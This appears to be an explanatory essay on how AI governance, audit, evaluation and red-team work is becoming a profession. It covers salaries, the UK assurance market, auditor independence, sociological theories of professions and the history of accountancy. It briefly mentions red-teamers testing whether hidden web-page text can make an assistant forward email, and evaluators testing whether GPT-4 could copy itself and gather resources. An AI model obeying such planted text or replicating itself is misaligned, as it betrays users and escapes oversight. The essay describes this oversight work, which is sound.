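# How AI oversight roles are becoming professions, and what that means for their independence

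## The rise of AI governance, audit and red-team work

AI oversight is the work of checking AI systems, and the organizations that build or use them, for harm, illegality and malfunction. A bank that scores loan applicants with a machine-learning model might employ someone to decide whether the model can go live, hire an outside firm to test it for bias, and ask a security team to try to make the bank's chatbot leak customer records. Anyone who does this work for a living is an AI overseer. Hardly any of these jobs existed in 2015. The field now has salary surveys and training courses, and the British government plans to turn part of it into a recognized profession.

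Much of the literature uses the broader term AI assurance. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), an interview study from the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and the Center for Democracy and Technology in Washington, follows the British government in defining it as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. Auditing and red-teaming are both forms of assurance. Strictly speaking, an audit is a structured examination of a system or organization against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion.

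Practice is much looser than that. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits that look beyond the AI model to the software, people and surroundings it works with. Nearly two-thirds proposed an audit method rather than applying an existing one. Davis, Martin and Moon compare these audits with those in aerospace, where the auditor must come from outside, follow a traceable process under a standard, and test at the level where the fault would occur. They note that what people call an AI audit often lacks independent oversight.

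### What the work consists of

A governance officer works inside a company that builds or uses AI, under a title such as head of responsible AI or chief ethics officer. The work is mostly meetings and assessments, and the main skill is often knowing whom to involve. According to *Mapping the Responsible AI Profession* (2025), a study by the British technology trade association techUK, governance officers write and maintain the company's AI rules, review systems for bias, train colleagues, brief executives and sometimes answer investors' questions.

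The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership body that now also covers AI, includes case studies of seven firms. One is the payments company Mastercard, where a team with a new AI project puts it through a risk assessment. The governance team screens the projects and concentrates on those that use personal information or could affect people, society or the company's reputation. Anything potentially high-risk goes to a council of senior leaders, chaired by the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer. The process produces concrete steps for the project team to take. The paperwork is written for colleagues, and little of it leaves the company.

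An auditor starts from a narrower question, such as whether a hiring tool treats men and women alike. The auditor spends the first days settling which version of the system to examine, what data will be available and which criteria to apply. For a hiring tool, the core of the testing can be simple arithmetic. The auditor works out what share of each group the tool passes to the next round, then divides each share by the highest one. If the tool advances 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.70, below the four-fifths mark that US regulators have long used as a rough sign of possible discrimination. Groves and colleagues call this a technical audit, since it deals with a system's inputs and outputs. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a team has gone through the required steps, and may never examine the model. Both kinds of audit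 produce a report with a conclusion. The client reads it first, and nobody else has to see it unless a law or a contract requires publication.

Evaluators do a related job on the models of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI. They often test a model's capabilities, such as whether it could break into a computer network, carry out a long task unsupervised, or help a novice make a pathogen. They give the model sets of tasks, often before its release, and report to the developer, which may publish a summary.

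Red-teamers probe a system as an adversary would, to find harmful behavior or weaknesses. A red-teamer can spend a whole week on one question, such as whether a line of text hidden in a web page can make an AI assistant forward someone's email. They try one phrasing after another, increasingly with software that generates variations, then record what worked, rate how serious it is and give the list to the engineers. After the engineers fix the problems, the red-teamer tests again. At the Canadian telecoms company TELUS, another of IAPP's cases, any employee can join a "Purple Team" that combines attack with repair and tests tools before staff or customers get them. The readers of red-team reports are mainly engineers and security staff. A report that lists no problems is weak evidence of safety, because the red-teamers may have run out of time or ideas.

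### How the jobs arose

Technology firms under political pressure and legal departments that anticipated problems created the first corporate posts. Google published principles for AI in June 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage. The software company Salesforce named a chief ethical and humane use officer at the end of that year. Outside the technology sector, the staffing company Randstad is an early case in IAPP's collection. Its legal and data protection department identified the legal implications of more advanced AI in 2018, and the company had a set of AI principles in 2019. At Mastercard, the privacy and data strategy teams had worked together for almost five years, at first on European data protection law, before the company merged their AI work into one program in 2022.

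techUK describes a shift from early advisory roles, often within human resources or sustainability teams, to direct oversight of AI development and deployment. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the approach of the European Union's AI Act sped up this change. By December 2023, IAPP (2023) had reported that 60% of organizations surveyed had a dedicated AI governance function or would probably set one up within a year.

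Algorithm audits have different origins. For decades, social scientists had sent out matched pairs of testers, alike except for race, to apply for the same apartment or job. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney of Harvard showed that online searches for names more common among Black Americans more often brought up advertisements suggesting an arrest record. In 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues, in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed the tester method as a general way to examine internet platforms. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, obtained the risk scores that a program called COMPAS had given to thousands of people arrested in Broward County, Florida. In May 2016 it reported that, among those who did not go on to reoffend, the program had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, against 23.5% of white defendants. The program's maker disputed the analysis. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and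 Timnit Gebru, in *Gender Shades*, tested three companies' face-analysis software on photographs of members of parliament and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

None of these people worked for the firms they examined or needed their permission. A commercial auditing trade developed alongside their work. In 2016 Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and critic of scoring systems, founded a consultancy that companies could hire to audit their own algorithms. New York City added to demand in July 2023, when it began enforcing a rule that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

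Red-teaming is older than AI governance or AI auditing. The name comes from military exercises in which a red side plays the enemy, and by the early 1970s the US Air Force was testing its computer systems by having teams attack them. Penetration testing later became an ordinary commercial service, and Microsoft formed a red team for AI in 2018. Language models then changed the job, because a traditional security tester looks for a way into a system, while an attack on a chatbot may need only well-chosen words typed into the box every customer uses. OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts to attack GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and that August about 2,200 people tested models from several developers at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas.

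Organizations that specialize in evaluating frontier models date from the same period. A team led by Beth Barnes at the Alignment Research Center, a California nonprofit, tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and gather resources. In December 2023 that team became a separate organization, METR. Apollo Research started in London in 2023. The British government opened its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, in November 2023.

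### Who does the work, and for what pay

The best figures on people in this field come from organizations with an interest in its growth. IAPP, which sells training and a certificate in AI governance, published its report on the profession with Credo AI, which sells governance software. Their spring 2024 survey drew more than 670 responses from 45 countries and territories, and 77% of the organizations surveyed were working on AI governance.

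Few organizations had built a separate department for AI governance. IAPP found that primary responsibility lay with privacy in 22% of organizations, with legal and compliance in another 22%, with IT in 17% and with data governance in 10%. Privacy's share is probably high because IAPP is an association of privacy professionals. The most senior AI governance employee ultimately reported to the general counsel or head of legal in 23% of cases, to the chief executive in 17% and to the chief information officer in 14%. The listed answers did not include the board of directors, though some of the 13% who chose "other" may have meant it. In Britain, techUK describes reporting lines to chief technology officers, chief data officers and, increasingly, dedicated heads of AI governance. The chief technology officer is often responsible for the products that need checking.

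Only 10 of 671 respondents expected to need no additional staff in the coming year, yet just 8% of organizations were recruiting an AI governance professional. Most likely, companies are giving the work to existing staff. *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (Kanthasamy, Saniuk-Heinig and Fischer, 2024) found that more than 80% of privacy professionals had taken on responsibilities beyond privacy, and techUK cites an IAPP figure of 69% of data protection professionals with AI oversight among their duties. But companies may have fewer of these people to draw on. ISACA (2026), an association of IT auditors and security specialists, found that the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year. Among IAPP's respondents, 64% also considered their AI governance budget insufficient. These findings are hard to reconcile with a forecast from IAPP, made while the EU's AI Act was still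 in draft, that the world would need hundreds of thousands of AI governance professionals "in short order".

Privacy is the most common route into the field, but techUK also lists philosophy, compliance, computer science, law, the social sciences and business management, without giving shares for each. Many early practitioners created their own jobs after noticing a gap in how their employer built AI, then slowly widened their remit to fill it. The study compares the field to privacy work 20 years ago, when there was no typical career path.

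*Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (Kanthasamy and Jones, 2025) surveyed more than 1,600 people in over 60 countries in March and April 2025.

| Work | Median salary (US dollars) |
|---|---|
| Privacy only | 123,000 |
| AI governance only | 151,800 |
| Privacy and AI governance | 169,700 |
| Legal and compliance roles, technology sector | 205,000 |
| Technical AI governance roles, technology sector | 221,000 |

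At least 77% of the respondents held an IAPP certificate, so the sample leans toward people already invested in this kind of career. Almost seven in ten received a bonus. No survey of similar size covers auditors or red-teamers, so their earnings are much harder to estimate.

### How large the market is

The most careful count of AI assurance firms is in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It estimates that 524 firms supply AI assurance goods and services in the UK, with 12,572 employees and £1.01 billion in gross value added (the value of their output minus what they buy from other firms). The consultancy Frontier Economics did the economic analysis.

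The 524 companies comprise 84 specialist assurance companies, 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 in-house adopters of AI. The largest group therefore consists of companies that build AI themselves, and only 16% of the total are specialists. Those 84 specialists, mostly very small, account for £0.36 billion of the £1.01 billion. Their number seems to have grown, since an earlier government study found only 17 in 2023, although a more thorough search could explain part of the rise. The count excludes nonprofits, universities and research institutes because they sell no commercial service, so it leaves out many of the people who examine AI systems without a client. A year later, DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cited both the 524 and a figure of 161 "UK-based assurance firms" from the same research.

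Two forecasts of the market's size in 2035 rest on different assumptions. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* projects £6.53 billion, assuming that growth continues at about the rate of the previous five years even if many present obstacles remain. That requires growth of roughly 18.5% a year for 11 years from the 2024 base. The roadmap's more recent figure of £18.8 billion depends on removing the barriers to widespread AI adoption, and would require about 30% a year. Both forecasts are unreliable because they extrapolate a young market's growth over a decade, and customers are still learning about the services on offer. In a survey of 1,347 British business leaders for DSIT, 94% were familiar with compliance audits but only 35% with red-teaming. techUK's *One year on* (2026), the notice for a September 2026 industry meeting, still gives the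 2024 market value as the current one and reports that the sector still has no professional body and no agreed list of the skills assurance workers need.

### First, second and third parties

People in the field classify assessments by how independent the assessor is of the company being assessed. Groves and colleagues describe three types. In a first-party assessment, a company examines its own products or practices. In a second-party assessment, an outside provider does so under a contract with the company. In a third-party assessment, the reviewers have no contract with the company, and in some other industries an institution such as a government appoints them.

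If a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants hires an auditor to test the software for bias, that auditor is second-party under the Ada Lovelace Institute's definition, but few others would call it that. In the government's roadmap, "third-party" providers include those working for the customers who buy their services. New York City's hiring rule requires an "independent auditor", whom the employer or the software vendor may hire. In the vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a second party is someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a buyer inspecting a supplier, and a body that certifies a company for a fee is a third party.

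| Who examines the system | By the Ada Lovelace Institute's definition | In common usage |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own staff | First-party | Internal |
| An outside auditor under contract to the firm | Second-party | "Third-party" or "independent" |
| Outsiders with no contract with the firm | Third-party | "Third-party" or "independent" |

As Groves and colleagues acknowledge, people sometimes call both second- and third-party audits "independent". A reader who sees the phrase "independent third-party audit" therefore learns only that the auditor came from outside, not who chose or paid them. It is clearer to call an outside auditor "client-paid" when the audited firm chooses and pays them, and "separately appointed" when somebody else does.

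Distance from developers also limits an evaluator's access. ProPublica did not need anyone's consent because it obtained the scores through a public-records request, but an outsider cannot normally inspect training data or test an unreleased model. Even auditors with a contract complain of limited access. DSIT lists lack of access to information among the main barriers for assurance providers, whose customers may worry about exposing trade secrets. An evaluator can also depend on a developer without taking its money. METR has said that it accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it needs their cooperation to see a model before release.

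### Certification, accreditation, registration and licensing

Certification recognizes that a person, a process or a management system meets a standard, and which of these is certified matters a great deal. IAPP's AI governance certificate, for instance, goes to a person who has passed an exam. A company can also have its AI management system certified against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard. This shows customers that the company has procedures for managing AI, but not whether any particular model works well.

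Accreditation is an authoritative body's recognition that an organization is competent to audit or certify others. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service grants it. Certificates in AI assurance skills existed by September 2025, but according to DSIT, none were issued by an organization that the Service had accredited, and their quality was hard to judge.

Registration puts a practitioner on an official list. Anyone paid to prepare US federal tax returns must get a number from the Internal Revenue Service, but doesn't have to pass an exam. Licensing also requires proof of competence before practice begins, as it does for dentists. Everyday usage is again unreliable, because British dentists "register" with the General Dental Council, which admits only people with a suitable qualification, so their registration is in effect a license. The distinction matters for AI overseers because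 an auditor can keep working after losing a voluntary certificate but not after losing a license.

Most AI overseers get their salary or fee from the firm whose systems they check. The firm sets the governance officer's bonus and decides whether to rehire the auditor the next year. Lawyers and accountants are also paid by their clients, but the public still expects them to refuse certain requests, partly because a professional body or a regulator can end their careers if they agree. Would making AI oversight a profession change whom its members answer to?

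## What makes an occupation a profession

Sociologists have argued for a century about what separates a profession from other skilled work, and their answers have different implications for whether its members can stand up to the people who pay them. The oldest method is a checklist. In 1915 Abraham Flexner, an American education reformer, told a conference of charity workers that a profession draws on learning, puts it to practical use, teaches it to newcomers, organizes itself and works for the good of others. He concluded that social work did not qualify, partly because social workers spent much of their time calling in other experts. Later lists kept most of these items. Cox and Corrall (2013), in *Evolving academic library specialities*, give the usual traits as a body of knowledge, autonomy, an association, a code of ethics, and high pay and status. But the lists never converged. Geoffrey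 Millerson, in *The Qualifying Associations* (1964), compared 21 authors' definitions and found 23 elements, none of which appeared in every definition.

A checklist of traits cannot explain where autonomy comes from, or whether it would survive pressure from a large client, because autonomy is itself one of the traits. The way professionals traditionally work and are paid offers a clue. *Professionalism and the Future of Librarianship* (Abbott, 1998) summarizes the textbook account, in which professionals usually work for themselves and collect their fee whether or not they succeed. A doctor who charges by the consultation, for example, earns the same whatever the diagnosis.

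### Wilensky's sequence of steps

In *The Professionalization of Everyone?* (1964), the American sociologist Harold Wilensky traced the history of eighteen occupations, rather than relying on a checklist, and found a typical order of events. People begin to do the work full time, then set up training schools, which sooner or later move into universities. They then form an association, campaign for legal protection of their field, and adopt a formal code of ethics. Some occupations departed from this order, which Wilensky attributed to ordinary struggles for power.

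Many readers took the sequence as a recipe. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1980), a short comment on the article, Wilensky recalled that many leaders of professional associations had asked him to help them achieve professional status, and that he had declined. He concluded that very few occupations would ever get the authority of medicine or law. Most would end up as hybrids, with associations that were neither trade unions nor professional bodies.

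Wilensky found that professionals who look mainly to their clients for approval weaken their colleagues' control over them. He also found that large organizations weaken the ideal of service more than they weaken autonomy, so a salaried expert may still choose their own methods but care less about anyone outside the organization. On this evidence, an occupation could complete all five steps and still have members who give clients and employers what they want.

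### Larson's market project

Magali Sarfatti Larson's *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977) draws on the history of medicine, law and engineering in Britain and the United States to describe a "professional project", an occupation's effort to create and control a market for its services. Customers can't inspect expert services before buying them, and the quality depends on the person who supplies them. The sellers therefore put every recruit through the same training and examinations to make practitioners alike, then persuade the state to keep out everyone else. This converts scarce knowledge into income and status, and the language of public service helps to justify the monopoly.

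On this account, professionals become independent of competitors and of laypeople who might judge their work. Independence from clients is at most a by-product. For example, a dentist with a full waiting room can turn away a difficult patient, but the theory gives no reason to expect the dentist to use this freedom for the public's benefit. Where a few rich clients buy most of the service, professionals may never gain this freedom, because losing one client would cost them too much income.

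### Abbott's competing jurisdictions

Wilensky and Larson each looked for a path that many occupations had followed. Abbott, in *The System of Professions* (1988), started instead from the fact that occupations compete for the same work, so one usually gains at another's expense. Abbott calls the link between an occupation and its work "jurisdiction", a recognized claim to handle a certain kind of problem, which occupations can win, defend and lose.

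Abbott divides professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. Suppose a crack appears in the wall of a house and the owner calls a structural engineer. In diagnosis, the engineer gathers the relevant facts and classifies the problem, perhaps as subsidence. Treatment is the remedy, such as new foundations under one corner. Inference is the reasoning in between, which the engineer needs when the diagnosis does not settle the remedy. Subsidence, for example, might come from clay soil that has shrunk and will swell again after rain, or from a leaking drain that is washing the soil away.

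A profession's claim to its work is strongest in inference, the reasoning that connects a diagnosis to a treatment, but the claim can also fail there. A builder with a printed guide could replace an engineer if every diagnosis led mechanically to one treatment, and outsiders would wonder whether the engineer knew anything if every case called for pure intuition. Wilensky similarly argued that knowledge supporting a claim to exclusive authority must be neither so general that laypeople already have it nor so narrow that someone can easily program it.

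Abstract knowledge connects the three parts. Practitioners seldom use theory directly in daily work, but it lets them redefine a problem as one for their occupation. In the early twentieth century, as Abbott recounts, American psychiatrists moved out of the mental hospitals and took over patients whom neurologists had been treating for what we would now call neuroses. They also pushed into criminal justice, and some wanted to turn all of it into a mental health system. A theory of the mind made that claim possible because psychiatrists could use it to explain a crime as a symptom. An occupation with only techniques cannot expand like this, and its practitioners have little to say in reply when a rival occupation describes their work in other terms.

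Occupations claim work in three arenas. In law, they seek statutes and court rulings on who may do the work, use a title or collect payment. These rights are precise and slow to change. In public opinion, they try to persuade people that a certain problem is theirs to handle, as most people already believe toothaches are for dentists. In the workplace, people settle who does what from day to day, and the boundaries between occupations become less clear. In a busy office, tasks go to whoever can manage them, and assistants learn much of the job by watching.

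An occupation's control over work can differ between arenas, such as the law and the workplace. For *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986), Abbott collected complaints by lawyers in England, New York and Pennsylvania about unqualified people doing legal work. Between 1937 and 1944, American lawyers signed national agreements with debt collectors, insurance agents, accountants and others over who could do which work. Abbott set these agreements aside because they had little to do with what happened in the workplace, and practitioners in the other fields seemed to ignore at least the state-level versions. In England, solicitors employed an estimated 75,000 managing clerks in 1939, about five for each solicitor. A clerk may draft a document that only a member of the profession can legally sign.

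A contest over work can end in several kinds of settlement. Full control is the one every occupation wants, and most get something less.

| Settlement | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | One occupation does the work and sets the terms | Surgeons and operations |
| Subordination | One occupation works under another's direction | Nurses carrying out doctors' orders |
| Division of labor | Each occupation controls part of the task | Architects and structural engineers |
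| Intellectual control | One occupation keeps the theory and lets others practice | Psychiatrists and psychotherapy in the mid-twentieth century |
| Division by client | Different occupations do similar work for different people | Psychiatrists for richer patients, social workers for poorer ones |
| Advisory role | One occupation may comment on work that another controls | Hospital chaplains and medical treatment |

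The settlement largely determines how much effect a refusal has. If a surgeon declines to operate, the patient must find another surgeon, who has had the same training and answers to the same rules. If an adviser objects, the occupation in control can proceed anyway. Abbott regarded advisory roles as unstable, since an occupation may hold one while entering or leaving a field.

Rivals also affect independence. An occupation that sets strict terms can lose work to a more accommodating competitor, which need not be another profession. In the 1986 study, American lawyers competed mainly with corporations, and British lawyers with arms of the state. Abbott later argued that organizations threaten professions more than machines or printed forms do, because they can take on work at every level of difficulty and outsiders often control them. For example, a hospital company decides how many doctors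 to hire and what equipment they use, even if the medical association disagrees.

Some later researchers think Abbott overemphasized conflict. Cox and Corrall suggest that his focus on competition may be a product of the 1980s, and that it fits less well in organizations that value collaboration. *Muscling in and Making Space*, on the surgical care of older people, uses his framework to examine how occupations reach cooperative settlements. These corrections are fair, but someone still has to make the final decision when occupations cooperate.

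Abbott rejected the idea that schools, associations and licenses carry an occupation upward by themselves. "There is no escalator," he told American librarians. A license does not protect an occupation when new knowledge transforms its work, or when the cost of equipment forces its members into large organizations. Any independence an occupation gains can therefore be lost. It depends on lasting control over the work, which members can lose while still holding their certificates.

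### Freidson's third logic

Eliot Freidson, a sociologist who had spent decades studying doctors, offered the most direct defense of professional independence. In his early work, he doubted that a commitment to service could define a profession because, as *The Changing Character of the Medical Profession* explains, it is hard to measure how a doctor's service orientation differs from a waiter's. At the time, he thought dominance set medicine apart, meaning control over its own work and the work of others in the field.

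Eliot Freidson's *Professionalism: The Third Logic* (2001) compares three ways to organize work, each in a pure form that never quite exists in practice. In a free market, customers decide what they want and workers compete to supply it. In a bureaucracy, managers write the rules and assign the tasks. Under professionalism, the occupation controls the work and the training, decides who qualifies, and negotiates the boundaries of its work with other occupations. Its members apply knowledge that requires judgment, and they believe that good work matters more than income or efficiency.

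These elements support one another. Shelter from competition lets practitioners do careful work that a customer might not pay for, and training outside the workplace gives them standards that did not come from an employer. Freidson also held that a professional may serve a value, such as justice or health, even against the wishes of a client or the state. His model therefore predicts independence only where the occupation controls its work. He expected credentials and monopolies to outlast professionals' freedom to decide what their work is for, which is the main justification for those privileges.

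Employers can also use talk of professional standards to discipline their staff, which the sociologist Julia Evetts, cited by Cox and Corrall, calls professionalism "from above". A company that tells its employees to "be professional" seldom means that they may overrule its decisions.

### Expertise, closure and autonomy

People often assume that expertise, closure and autonomy go together in a profession. Expertise is the ability to do work that untrained people cannot do. Closure is the exclusion of people who lack a given qualification or permission. *Boundary work and social closure* lists registration, examinations and limits on training places among the usual means. Autonomy is the power to decide how to do the work, including the power to reach a conclusion that the client or employer dislikes.

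The law can close an occupation partly, by reserving only its title, or more fully, by reserving the work itself. NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, in *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI*, note that every Canadian province and territory restricts the title "software engineer", but that controls on the work differ from place to place. They also counted 229 regulated professions in Ireland, including letting agents and road transport managers, so legal closure is neither rare nor confined to prestigious occupations.

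Hospital nursing shows that an occupation can have expertise and closure without much autonomy. Nurses train for years, and in most rich countries nobody may practice as a registered nurse without the required qualification. Yet doctors have traditionally decided the treatment. Under this arrangement, a nurse who thinks a patient needs a different drug can question the order, and can refuse to give a dose that looks dangerous, but cannot prescribe the alternative. Lawmakers began to let nurses prescribe only long after nurses had their expertise and their register. *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries* describes considerable growth over two decades in the number of countries that allow it, though what nurses may do in practice varies widely.

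A profession can be autonomous as a whole even if its individual members are not. A national bar association might write its own rules and run its own disciplinary hearings without government interference, while a lawyer with one large client finds it almost impossible to refuse that client. A professional body that calls its field independent may mean only that the field governs itself.

### From professional status to independence

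The general argument that professional status makes people independent runs as follows:

1. A professional has special knowledge, so the client must rely on the professional's judgment.
2. The professional owes a duty to the public as well as to the client.
3. Fellow professionals can punish anyone who breaks that duty, and can end a career.
4. The professional's livelihood does not hang on one client or employer.
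5. Therefore a professional who meets improper pressure can recognize it, has reasons to refuse, and can afford to.

The argument needs all four premises. An expert with no duty to the public might use the client's ignorance to charge more, and one who fears both the disciplinary board and losing their only client has no safe option when the two conflict.

Special knowledge is the easiest premise to accept, but it gives experts less power over their clients than it seems to. A client who cannot assess an expert's judgment can still tell whether it is convenient, and can look for another expert who will give a more convenient one. Large companies also employ their own experts. The public has neither option, so it depends most on the expert's honesty. *Profession and Professional Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, warns that a group with exclusive expertise could use it solely for its own benefit.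 *Medicine and Law as Model Professions* (2013) bases its case for professionalism on situations where neither private contracts nor government regulation protects people. This is a good reason to want experts who feel a duty to the public, but it is not evidence that they do.

Critics deny that professions put the public's interest ahead of their own. C. Wright Mills, in Wilensky's summary, saw in the established professions the "venality and fakery of a used car dealer", and Larson's theory explains why a group with purely economic aims would still write a code of ethics. Two US Supreme Court cases offer evidence for the critics' view. In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), a couple buying a house needed a lawyer to examine the title. They wrote to 36 lawyers, and none of the 19 who replied would charge less than the local bar association's minimum fee. The Court ruled that antitrust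 law applied and noted, as Clark (2012) recounts, that the prospect of professional discipline had helped keep the price up. Three years later, it struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended as necessary to protect public safety.

These cases prove that professional bodies sometimes use ethics rules to protect their members' incomes, but not that every professional duty exists for that purpose. A rule can serve both members and the public. The philosopher John T. Sanders argues that describing codes only as obligations to outsiders, or only as devices for the professionals' own interests, is incomplete. Whether a code supports independence depends on what it requires. Much professional ethics concerns loyalty to the client, and a code that demands loyalty and confidentiality may make it harder for professionals to warn anybody else.

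Peer discipline is supposed to settle such doubts. *Professional Licensure Organizational Behavior and the Public Interest* describes the traditional claim that professionals work conscientiously without supervision and that the profession will act on the rare occasions when someone does not. Abbott thought that malpractice lawyers did more to discipline American doctors than the doctors' own boards. Favoritism toward a client poses a further problem because disciplinary bodies depend heavily on complaints, and a client who has received an undeservedly good report has no reason to complain. The people misled by the report may never find out, and colleagues who notice may keep quiet because they want the same client's business next year.

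The theories are weakest on how professionals earn a living. They were based on the doctor or lawyer in private practice with many small clients, a pattern that Abbott saw disappearing from both fields. Muzio and Kirkpatrick (2011), in *Professions and Organizations*, observe that sociologists long neglected the organizations where professionals work. One influential scheme listed practitioners, users, the state and universities as the key actors in a profession's development, but included little about employers. Even self-employment does not guarantee freedom. According to *Professionalism and Monopoly of Expertise*, a study of American lawyers in the 1930s, mainly economically secure lawyers can look beyond their clients' immediate demands, because most others are too busy making a living. The study is about who has time for the profession's public affairs, but money worries surely also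 make it harder to turn a client away.

NiFhaolain and colleagues try to make this premise true by law. They propose a licensed "AI architect" who would have to approve certain AI systems, with duties that override an employer's instructions and a regulator that could strike off anyone who breached them. They model the role on company solicitors in England and Wales, whose employer is in effect their only client but whose professional principles put the wider public interest first when the two conflict. An employer could not lawfully dismiss an AI architect for carrying out those duties. This protection would help an employee who can prove why they were dismissed, but it would do much less for an outside contractor, whose client can wait for the contract to end and hire someone else.

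## How accountants, engineers and privacy officers won their standing

The licensed AI architect is still a proposal, but three older occupations have won some legal standing for comparable work. Accountants check a company's figures on behalf of outsiders, engineers answer for structures whose safety the public can't judge, and privacy officers watch how their own employer uses personal data. This section compares what event or law created the demand for each occupation, which rivals lost the work, what protection the law gave, and how far its members could then contradict the people who paid them.

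### Accountants and the compulsory audit

British accountants owed much of their early standing to insolvency work, which their strongest rivals, lawyers, didn't want. The Bankruptcy Act of 1831 listed accountants among the people who could administer a bankrupt's estate, and left lawyers out. According to a history summarized by the Australian site Murrays Legal, the work paid modestly by the standards of established lawyers and called for commercial skill, and the lawyers did not protest their exclusion.

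Edinburgh's accountants formed a society in 1853 and obtained a royal charter the next year. Walker's *The Genesis of Professional Organization in Scotland* places this in the context of a debate over defects in how Scotland handled insolvent estates. In England, the Companies Act of 1862 created the post of official liquidator for companies that were closing down. It brought in so much revenue that people called it the "accountants friend", according to ICAEW, the English chartered body. A new bankruptcy law in 1869 added more work. Societies formed in London, Liverpool, Manchester and Sheffield during the 1870s, and the London one at first refused to admit anyone from the provinces. A royal charter merged the members of five English societies into ICAEW in May 1880, according to Boys's *The mystery of the missing members*.

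Historians disagree about how much the legislation explains. New laws clearly made accountants richer, but Kedslie, in a thesis on the period from 1850 to 1900, points out that the Scottish societies existed well before the 1862 Act, the most lucrative of those laws. The Industrial Revolution had increased the number of accountants in Scotland, but those newcomers did not found the early societies.

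A charter protected little more than a title. Anyone could still offer to keep or check a firm's books. ICAEW's *Tracing an accountancy ancestor* (2008) counts at least 29 accounting societies in the hundred years after 1853. Parliament made audits compulsory for registered companies in 1844, dropped the requirement in 1856 and restored it in 1900. It did not require the auditors of public companies to hold a professional qualification until the late 1940s.

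### The American debate over government auditors

In the United States, the decisive event was the stock market crash of 1929. A Senate investigation led by the lawyer Ferdinand Pecora exposed abuses on Wall Street and, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight*, laid the factual foundation for the Securities Act of 1933. Audits were already common by then. Since April 1932, the New York Stock Exchange had asked companies applying for a listing to promise annual independent audits, and senators heard that 85% of its listed companies had them.

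The drafters of the 1933 Securities Act gave auditors little thought. Fritz (2012), the curator of an online gallery on the history of accounting standards, writes that early drafts called for an audit only if a company's statements seemed doubtful. *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors* (Wiesen, 1978), the main study of the legislative record, describes the Senate bill as providing for audits by government employees, paid for by companies' registration fees.

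Colonel Arthur Carter, managing partner of the accounting firm Haskins & Sells, persuaded the Senate committee to drop that idea. He argued that accountants who had audited a company for 20 years could examine it faster and more cheaply than officials could. He doubted that the government could recruit five or six hundred suitable people, though he conceded under questioning that it might if it paid enough. He also objected that government involvement would make investors rely too heavily on financial statements, which he thought could never be more than opinions.

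The senators also asked about another rival group, controllers, who run a company's accounts from the inside and had their own association of 2,000 members. Senator Barkley asked whether a controller wasn't much the same as an auditor. Carter replied that a controller takes orders from superiors and so is not independent. Barkley also asked who audited the auditors, and Carter answered, "Our conscience."

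Nobody seems to have gone on to ask whether an auditor whom the company hires and pays is really so different from a controller. Wiesen found that the hearings did not focus on independence, even though federal auditors would have removed the direct payment from company to auditor. The committee chairman hurried Carter along after fewer than eight pages of testimony. The result was not a considered verdict for client-paid audits, because the senators had no detailed plan for government audits to compare them with, and the proposed fees would have paid for only very limited ones.

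A proposal to license auditors federally got even less attention. In 1934 Robert Healy, chief counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, told senators he hoped for stronger federal regulation of accountants and suggested that accountants might report to shareholders rather than directors. The chairman said the committee had enough to deal with already.

Accountants still gained a great deal. The 1933 Act and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 gave independent accountants a legal role in the statements that companies must file when they sell securities to the public or list them on an exchange. State laws already protected the title of certified public accountant, which about 15,000 people held. The new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had the power to set accounting rules, but Fritz notes that it lacked the resources, so it left most of the work to the profession. American auditors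 also largely policed themselves until the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. They gained all this while two national associations were fighting over which of them represented the profession, which suggests that a united professional body is less essential than its advocates tend to think.

Accountants also gained their standing before anyone had settled what an audit was. Healy admitted to the Senate in 1933 that he did not know what auditors did, and in 1937, as an SEC commissioner, he recalled how hard it had been to find a definition of the word. Good textbooks existed, but Wiesen could find no evidence that most firms followed them. Auditors did not have to inspect a client's inventory or write to its debtors until after a scandal at the drug company McKesson & Robbins, which had reported inventory that did not exist.

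In a letter to the stock exchange in February 1933, nine leading accounting firms set out how independent they thought an auditor should be. If management's conclusions were "manifestly unsound", the auditor should say so in the report. If the difference was minor and management's judgment was not unreasonable, the auditor should not object. This gave auditors a recognized way to dissent, and the 1933 Act added a reason to use it by making accountants liable to investors for misstatements. But the law only required a company to have an auditor. The company could still replace the one it had, so the requirement guaranteed work for the occupation as a whole but not for any particular firm.

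The foreword to Wiesen's study concludes that both sides in a later dispute overstated the significance of Congress's 1933 decision about auditors. Some SEC staff held that Congress had made auditors an arm of government and that they should report a client's lawbreaking to the authorities. Their opponents held that Congress, by rejecting federal auditors, had endorsed a confidential relationship between auditor and management.

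### Engineers and the duty to the public

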